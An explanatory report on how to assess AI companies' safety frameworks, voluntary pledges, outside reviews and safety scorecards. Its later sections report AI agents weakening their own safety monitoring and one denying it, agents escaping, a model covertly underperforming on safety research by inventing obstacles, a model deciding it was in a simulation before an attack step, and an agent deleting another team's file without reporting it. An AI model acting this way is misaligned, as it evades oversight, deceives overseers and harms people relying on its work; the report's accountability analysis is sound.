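# Judging AI companies' ethical self-regulation: what can be assessed, and by what standard

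## What AI companies have promised, and to whom

Self-regulation means that a company or industry sets and applies its own rules beyond what the law requires. Much of AI safety currently depends on it. The companies building the most capable AI systems largely decide for themselves which dangers to test for, which safeguards to add, when a model is ready for release and what customers may do with it. They publish many of these rules and ask governments, customers and their own staff to rely on them, though critics doubt that anyone should.

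A *frontier developer* is a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly qualify, and Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies compete with them. Their models write software and carry out long research tasks, and these skills are hard to separate from those needed to attack a computer network or develop a biological weapon.

### What a safety framework contains

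A *safety framework* is the document in which a frontier developer says which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed at the end of 2025. Under most of them, if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further.

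That level of ability is a *capability threshold*. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Anthropic, for example, sets one at the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The safeguards are *mitigations*, which are any measures that lower the risk from a model. For this threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists automated filters that screen for dangerous exchanges, controls on who may use the model without those filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways round them, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

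A framework also specifies who makes the decisions. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release may go ahead. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, then receive the report. They must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

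In August 2026, OpenAI gave a public example of applying a threshold. The highest level for cyberattacks in its framework, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. Astra, then an unreleased model, performed well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached this level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the day after the company reached that conclusion, staff tightened security, extended automated monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. A framework can therefore change what a company does, but OpenAI itself had written the threshold, run the first tests, interpreted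 them and chosen the response, although it also planned to have government agencies and some outside organisations test the model.

Other frameworks are vaguer. Of the twelve that METR reviewed, it found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve included provisions for revising them.

### How usage rules differ

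A usage policy constrains a company's customers, whereas a safety framework constrains the company itself. The policy lists what customers may not do with a model, and the company enforces it by blocking requests or closing accounts. For example, Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* announces changes meant to stop people from using the company's models to find new or better ways of breaking widely used encryption.

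A company can move a risk from its safety framework to its usage rules. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* removed the risk of large-scale persuasion by models from the company's framework, and OpenAI now addresses it partly by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. The restriction may work well, but it is a different kind of promise because it doesn't make a model's release depend on a test result. Companies can also loosen their usage rules. Several that once broadly prohibited military work now seek it, a change that Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, remarked on in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

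### The promises from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to protect model weights from theft, develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and test models before release, partly with outside experts. Eight more companies joined that September. The text was short and general and carried no penalties.

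Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. It promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy in those terms. People in the field call this a pause commitment, because a company that lacked the safeguards would have to stop. It was also, at least on its face, a *unilateral commitment*, one that a company makes whatever its competitors do. OpenAI followed with its own framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

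At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea obtained the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from sixteen companies based in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. The companies promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit*). Those without a safety framework were to publish one before the next summit (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). France held that summit in February 2025.

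Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025 twelve of them had frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, listed six signatories that had published none, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China. The remaining two, IBM and Samsung, had published something narrower. The Seoul pledge probably sped the spread of frameworks, since only three companies had detailed ones when they signed. But close to a third of the signatories missed the deadline, and the pledge carried no penalty for missing it.

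Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observed in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions had begun in 2025 to make some of these practices legal requirements. California was one of them, with Senate Bill 53.

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would let less careful companies set the pace. By July, a panel of reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned theirs, which the panel called "moving the goalposts", as quoted by Axios. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and several of the reviewers share its concerns, so this is a critic's reading. In Anthropic's case, though, the change is plain from the text. Some of its once unconditional promises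 are now recommendations to the whole industry, and some are *competitor-contingent commitments*, promises whose force depends on what competitors do.

In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and six companies signed a new safety accord with the White House. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Amodei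 presented such steps as voluntary. Anthropic thus paused within a year of withdrawing a promise to pause, which is a reason to look at companies' conduct as well as the text of their promises.

### Who writes the rule and who can punish a breach

These promises fall into four arrangements. They differ in who writes the rule and in what can happen to a company that breaks it.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who can punish a breach | Example |
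|---|---|---|---|
| One company's own rule | The company | Nobody with legal power; staff, customers and investors can object or leave | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Joint industry rule | Several companies, often through an industry body | The other members, by criticism or exclusion | Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body |
| Pledge to a government | Companies and officials together | The government, but only by political pressure | White House commitments of 2023; Seoul commitments of 2024 |
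| Company rule backed by law | The company, on subjects that the law lists | The state, through legal penalties | Frameworks under California's Senate Bill 53 |

A company can change the rules it writes for itself. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The board approves each change after consulting the trust. The company publishes a list of what it altered, so people outside it can easily see the revisions, but they have no way to refuse one.

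The AI industry still has few joint rules. The Frontier Model Forum has published a brief on what a safety framework should contain, but a company that ignores it pays no fine. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed that the company had been cooperating on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

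A pledge to a government has a powerful witness but sometimes no means of enforcement, and the public may not see its terms. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that President Trump called the September 2026 accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The month before, the White House and leading AI companies had agreed on a voluntary framework. Washington kept its contents private, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), so outsiders cannot hold the companies to it.

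Under the fourth arrangement, *enforced self-regulation*, the company writes its own rules and the state penalises it for breaking them. Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The company still chooses most of the content, but breaking its own framework can now also be illegal. The effect depends on which document the law covers. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its statutory duties. Anthropic still describes the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so readers cannot assume that a court would enforce a promise in it.

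### Three questions

Outsiders judging a company's rules face two separate questions. *Compliance* is whether the company did what its rules say, and *adequacy* is whether those rules, if followed, would make the risk acceptable. A company can comply perfectly with a rule that is far too weak, and a check on compliance will not reveal the weakness. Anthropic, for example, has committed to commissioning an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures, but it expressly excludes substantive outcomes from that review.

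A second question is whether the rules bind companies at all without enforceable law. The retreat from pause commitments suggests that companies can abandon a voluntary promise just when keeping it would start to hurt them. Companies reply that competition can also reward restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those employers almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so. Amodei has a stake in this claim. The spread of safety frameworks from one company to twelve in a little over two years is consistent with it, but governments at Seoul were also pushing for such frameworks, and the two influences are hard to separate.

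A company can be measured against its own promises, the conduct of its rivals, the best practice available, a fixed level of risk, or the world as it would be if the company did not exist. Comparison with rivals is a *relative standard*. An *absolute standard*, such as a fixed level of risk, does not depend on what competitors do. Comparison with a world without the company is a *counterfactual standard*.

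These standards disagree mainly under what philosophers call *partial compliance*, where some of those who share a duty do not do their part. Suppose that five companies each have a model that could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and that four have released theirs with weak filters. A fifth release with equally weak filters would add little danger, because anyone who wants such help can already get it. The fifth model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds compared with a stated baseline, is small, but its *absolute risk*, the total risk it poses, is as large as that of the others. If the fifth company held back, it would lose customers and influence and leave the public almost as exposed as before, which is a serious reason to take rivals into account. But each of the other four can defend keeping its model on the market in the same way, so every company can truthfully call its own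 contribution small while the danger they created together remains.

Companies' thresholds depend on the baseline they choose. In the frameworks that METR compared at the end of 2025, OpenAI measured a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's careless release would not change the threshold. Meta's thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a natural reading, a model no longer meets that condition once a competitor's model offers the same help.

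## Checking whether a promise was kept and whether it was enough

Compliance and adequacy require different evidence. To check compliance, an outsider needs the text of the rule and a record of whether the company took the required action, on time, whenever the rule applied. It is harder to check adequacy, meaning whether following the rule would keep the risk acceptable. That depends on what the model can do, how well the safeguards hold up against people trying to get round them, and how much risk is acceptable, which is a value judgement that no audit can settle.

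Whether a company kept a promise and whether the promise was enough are separate questions. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days later than its policy allowed. It judged that this breach posed minimal risk, and a three-day delay is not evidence that the rule itself was too weak.

A later change to the same policy shows the reverse. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. Since May 2026 it has covered only models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) points out that, by Anthropic's account in August, its models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the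 threat that concerns it. That may be right, but Anthropic's compliance with the new threshold can't show whether the wording is better.

It can be hard to judge whether a company kept a promise, or whether the promise was enough, because the promise may be too vague to break and outsiders may lack access to evidence of a breach.

### Whether the wording allows a verdict

A promise with a date is the easiest to check. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety framework and said it would release a revised version within three months. It missed the May deadline, as TechCrunch reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025), and published the finished framework in August. Outsiders could see that xAI was late, but they couldn't judge from the date whether the framework was any good.

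It is less clear whether Google kept its promise. In the White House commitments of 2023, it had promised to publish reports on significant new public releases, including the safety tests it had run. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and published a safety document for it about three weeks later. Google justified the delay by saying that the March version was experimental. Time's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025) reports that sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. Much of the disagreement is about whether a model can be open to the public and still not count as released.

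A dispute over Claude Mythos Preview also concerns the word "public". Anthropic announced the model, which has exceptional hacking ability, on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its risk analysis whenever it publicly deployed one significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report. The policy did not define public deployment. Anthropic published the discussion on the day of the announcement, but according to the announcement, many of its launch partners, a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, had already been using the model for several weeks.

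An online critic argued in *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* that the company had probably broken its rule. The critic's best evidence was the system card, the technical document released with Mythos, which cited this rule to explain why Anthropic was publishing the discussion. Anthropic seemed to regard the April release as a public deployment, although it reached only the launch partners and some 40 other organisations. If access for 40 organisations counts as public, the critic saw no principled reason why access for the launch partners should not count too. The partners' software also runs across much of the internet, so a model with dangerous tendencies could have done extensive damage there.

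The reading most favourable to Anthropic came from a commenter who does not work for the company, and it holds that a deployment is public only when ordinary people can use the model, so the duty had not arisen even on 7 April. The passage in the system card that is awkward for this reading might have been copied from an earlier card, or written when Anthropic still planned a general release. Others replied that the policy would then not cover giving a model to selected outsiders, though it covered both internal use and general release. One objected to the whole defence because a company that writes ambiguous promises should not get the benefit of the weaker reading once somebody complains.

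The ordinary meaning of "public" supports Anthropic, although the company's own system card supports the critic. This isn't enough to establish a breach, but Anthropic can be faulted for the drafting, since it wrote the rule and could have defined the word in a sentence.

The policy's other deadline was even harder to enforce. Anthropic had to publish the same kind of discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Its staff began using Mythos on 24 February, 42 days before the discussion appeared. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers did not intend, as very low but higher than for earlier models. People could disagree about whether such a small increase is "significant", and the critic found this alleged breach doubtful. The larger flaw is that the 30 days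 began only when Anthropic made its determination, and the policy set no deadline for making it, so a company could wait for months and still be on time.

Anthropic revised its approach to these updates in May. The critic doubted that such details matter much to catastrophic risk in themselves, but worried that a company unable to follow its own checklist on an easy question would do no better on a hard one under pressure.

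### What an outside reviewer can see

Companies publish their promises, but most of the evidence about whether they kept them is not public. METR has had more access to that evidence than most outsiders. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the danger from AI agents used inside companies. METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company rates the catastrophic risks from its models every three to six months.

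Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated as "very low" the risk that models could do the work of scientists and engineers, and so speed up the development of dangerous technologies or of AI itself. Most of the tests meant to measure this ability had become too easy for Anthropic's models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The survey asked whether Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

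METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious weaknesses in that survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. The survey's title and opening lines also told respondents that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a threshold, and METR thought this might encourage them to say it had not.

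Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had either misread the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

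METR also objected to Anthropic's inference that the risk was low because its model could not fully automate research. Progress might still speed up enormously if AI ran every experiment and analysed every result while people chose the direction.

METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model, and because months of public use had produced no credible sign of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic was therefore probably right about the risk, but the evidence in its report did not establish that. Someone reading only the public report could have suspected this gap but would have had trouble showing it, because the wording of the survey and the missing answer were known only from material that Anthropic shared privately.

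The review also affected the report. METR wrote two versions of its review, one on the report as it stood in late April and one that allowed for corrections Anthropic planned to make. The second version dropped the complaint about the missing answer, but METR (2026) recommended the original to readers because it assessed the report as METR had first received it.

METR's access and Anthropic's control over publication changed from one review to the next. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined one part of the August report on fairly narrow terms. The following month, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) and a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), drew on far more internal data.

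| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research | The report, a private supplement, and answers to questions | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| August report, misalignment | The internal version of the report only | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| August report, automated research, with companion study | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence from the companion study |

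In the November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic, by contrast, had said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines "dramatic acceleration" as AI progress at double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, with automation plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the change. Meeting this threshold triggers further duties, including an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's companion study put recent progress at about twice the earlier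 rate, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that it already had. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally, and had neither worked on the study nor seen the unredacted version.

So even a numerical threshold leaves room for dispute. A range of 1.3 to 3 includes values both below and above it. The policy also allows Anthropic to rely on what it "observes or expects", and somebody has to decide which earlier period to compare with and how much of the change to attribute to AI.

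The companion study also shows a drawback of deep access. Anthropic gave METR internal figures on how it trains its models, along with test scores, forecasts and interviews with staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could be dangerous. But readers have to take METR's word for the strongest part of its case. METR was allowed to say that redactions had occurred and to list, in general terms, the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

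Under the earlier veto, a company could block a review and readers might not hear of it. Anthropic did not block METR's sharp criticism of the February report. METR has said that it wants to limit companies to redactions in future.

An outside evaluation can also depend on evidence from the company being evaluated. In its unpaid evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before the September release, METR (2026) ran a small number of its own tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

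For its August report, Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model's review called the section it examined largely faithful, but objected to the redaction of one entire incident. According to the review, the incident was highly informative about the model's alignment, and Anthropic could have described it in general terms. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. Although a company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, readers did learn from its review that the incident mattered.

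### Staff as a source of evidence

Employees see more than reviewers, who see only what a company agrees to show them, and can tell reviewers which questions to ask. Anthropic has an internal policy on reporting breaches of its safety rules and protecting the people who report them. In March 2026 it announced that the policy now also gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Reports made under the policy go to the company and may not reach anyone outside it.

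OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how contested communication with outsiders can be. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that the company's stated objection was to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

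These accounts are partly compatible. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate safety work, and a company can enforce a sound rule in a way that frightens other staff. OpenAI has good reasons to control some information, since security details and research methods can be dangerous in the wrong hands. The public accounts leave open exactly what the researchers told METR and whether their jobs permitted it, which outsiders would need to know to judge the case.

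The dismissals still matter for how much outsiders can learn. METR had investigated OpenAI's agent failures that summer, and Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, credit it with helping to show in August that the failures were much worse than the first announcements had implied. They are among the industry's harshest critics, but if they are right about this, METR's conversations with OpenAI staff are valuable to the public, and a rule that leaves employees unsure which conversations are allowed will make them say less. Clear terms can reduce that uncertainty. During the February review, a small METR team worked under a nondisclosure agreement and was allowed to discuss the private material with Anthropic employees in a shared chat channel, so the company knew who had the information and its employees knew whom they could talk to.

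### Why more disclosure can look like worse conduct

Outsiders see only the failures that a company, or someone else, noticed and made public. Suppose one company's AI agents misbehave 20 times in a year, and the company detects 80% of these cases and publishes all of those, for a public count of 16. Another company's agents misbehave 100 times, but it detects only 20% of the cases and publishes half of those, for a count of 10. A scorecard that simply counted public incidents would favor the second company, despite its having five times as many failures, because it detected and published a smaller share of them.

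It is hard to tell from OpenAI's recent disclosures whether its agents behave worse than its rivals' agents. By 16 October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Days later it described two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied having done so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A rival with no published cases might have better-behaved agents, weaker monitoring or more reluctance to disclose incidents.

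Disclosure can also come late. Yudkowsky and colleagues date the first escapes of agents inside OpenAI to May and complain that the company was not even partly open about them until the end of July. A company that publishes a long list after months of silence deserves less credit than one that publishes each case as it finds it, but more than one that never publishes.

OpenAI's admission had one clear benefit, because it led a competitor to check its own test records. A letter to Anthropic published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, reconstructs what happened from the company's own answers. Anthropic's earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months. The company began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one case, according to the letter, Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a software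 package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. The dates support the letter's hostile conclusion that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught these incidents.

In its August risk report, Anthropic admitted a failure that was in some ways worse. Between May 2025 and April 2026, its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of suspicious requests, so the ordinary review process had no logged requests to examine. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could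 not have screened out even a low-skilled attacker.

Anthropic then used another of its models to search the old conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The company's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the safety testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised the risk in the real world, but it changed its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and acknowledged that other failures of the same kind were now more likely. The filters were a reasonable safeguard in principle, but they did not run on this traffic for eleven months, and Anthropic had not considered these platforms at all when it assessed the risk in its February report.

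In the same August report, Anthropic raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* linked the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. A reader comparing the two reports would think the company had become more dangerous, although part of the change came from its greater caution about what it claimed to know.

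Some commentators did allow for this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought somewhat better of Anthropic after reading the August report, having expected mistakes at least as bad but not that the company would reveal them all. Mowshowitz was less impressed by Anthropic's assurance that its monitoring would detect a model behaving dangerously, because the company had missed three cases of its models hacking real websites until events at OpenAI prompted a search. A company's openness about the failures it knows of is good evidence that it is honest, but weaker evidence that few others remain undiscovered.

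OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that a model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. This is a harder problem for anyone relying on a company's own checks. OpenAI staff had seen the model, GPT-6 Astra, abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the researchers presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as work to make AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI conceded that for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, an open refusal would arguably have been right.

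A company that uses such a model to help test its safeguards could publish weak results in good faith. OpenAI also chose to publish a finding that makes both its model and its monitoring look bad. Anyone judging the company by a simple count of failures would hold that finding against it.

It would be fairer to compare companies on how they found a failure, how many records they searched, and how long the failure lasted before anyone noticed. Anthropic's account of the missing filters is unusually detailed about the search, but it also shows that a safeguard was off for eleven months before the company noticed.

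## Scorecards that grade AI companies

Few people will read a company's safety framework, its risk reports and METR's reviews of them. A scorecard reduces such material to a grade or percentage so that journalists, customers and legislators can compare companies quickly. The meaning of a score depends on what the graders examined, which has differed considerably between scorecards.

### How the AI Safety Index works

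The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one of the broadest scorecards. Its fourth edition, Summer 2026, came out in July. The institute's staff chose 37 indicators, each covering a particular practice or result, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. They kept 35 from the previous edition and added two, on serious incidents involving a company's products and on military use of its models. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10).

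The staff then chose nine companies, based on how capable their models were on a public leaderboard in April 2026 and whether they were still investing in new ones. They included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. They collected evidence up to 3 June, including system cards, research papers, company policies, news reports and the results of public safety tests. They also sent each company a 35-question survey about information that companies seldom publish, such as their financial ties to the outsiders who test their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it.

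Seven outside experts graded the companies on this evidence. Each gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domains to get an overall score.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
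|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers how well they are prepared to control future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Six of the nine failed. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leaders, which scored higher mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

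The reviewers' comments are often more informative than the grades. In risk assessment, for example, the top three companies all received a C+. The reviewers wrote that none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harmful things, and that almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI had disclosed that some external testing finished only after staff had been using the model widely for some time.

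For safety frameworks, the institute borrowed a rubric from SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management. It has four parts:

- *Risk identification*: whether the company searches systematically for dangers, including by having people attack its models.
- *Risk analysis and evaluation*: whether it turns a general statement about acceptable risk into measurable thresholds that trigger a specific response.
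- *Risk treatment*: whether its safeguards cover the whole life of a model, with continuous monitoring.
- *Risk governance*: whether it is clear who is responsible for each risk, and whether anyone independent oversees them.

SaferAI also supplied much of the evidence, but the institute's reviewers did the scoring. They complained that thresholds were rarely numerical and that independent oversight was weak at every company with a framework. Publishing a framework earned little by itself. xAI received a D because its framework names nobody with the authority to act when a model reaches a threshold. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework and scored only slightly lower, with some credit for signing general commitments and having safety teams.

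### Promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping the original wording. For example, the commitment to protect model weights becomes three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it restricts access to staff who need it.

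They used these questions to score 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in 2024. They counted only what a company had itself published by the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports. A company got a point if its documents showed it had done what the question asked.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%, eleven of the sixteen scored zero and nobody got full marks. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the company scores it lists work out at 17%.)

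This study measures whether a company kept its promises, as far as its own documents show, whereas the index's reviewers mostly judge whether a company's measures are adequate. Meta earned two thirds of the points for its White House promises but got a D+ in the index. The two results cover different periods, but they would be compatible even if they covered the same one, because they measure different things.

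Some of the points are also poor evidence of effort. Fourteen of the 16 companies received full credit for marking AI-generated content, but many of them make no models that produce audio or images and so had nothing to mark. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them, because the White House text was too vague to determine how to weigh the two.

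### Testing how models behave

Both scorecards rely mainly on documents, although the index also counts some safety test results. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, tests models directly. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, publishes results on 17 benchmarks. The company keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

The benchmark described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. Each model attempts 25 scenarios set in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another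 team was still using and did not report it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Ukrainian outlet InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

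| Scorecard | What it grades | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Company practices, against reviewers' standards | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |
| Wang and colleagues | White House promises kept, according to company documents | 80.0% | 83.3% | 76.7% |
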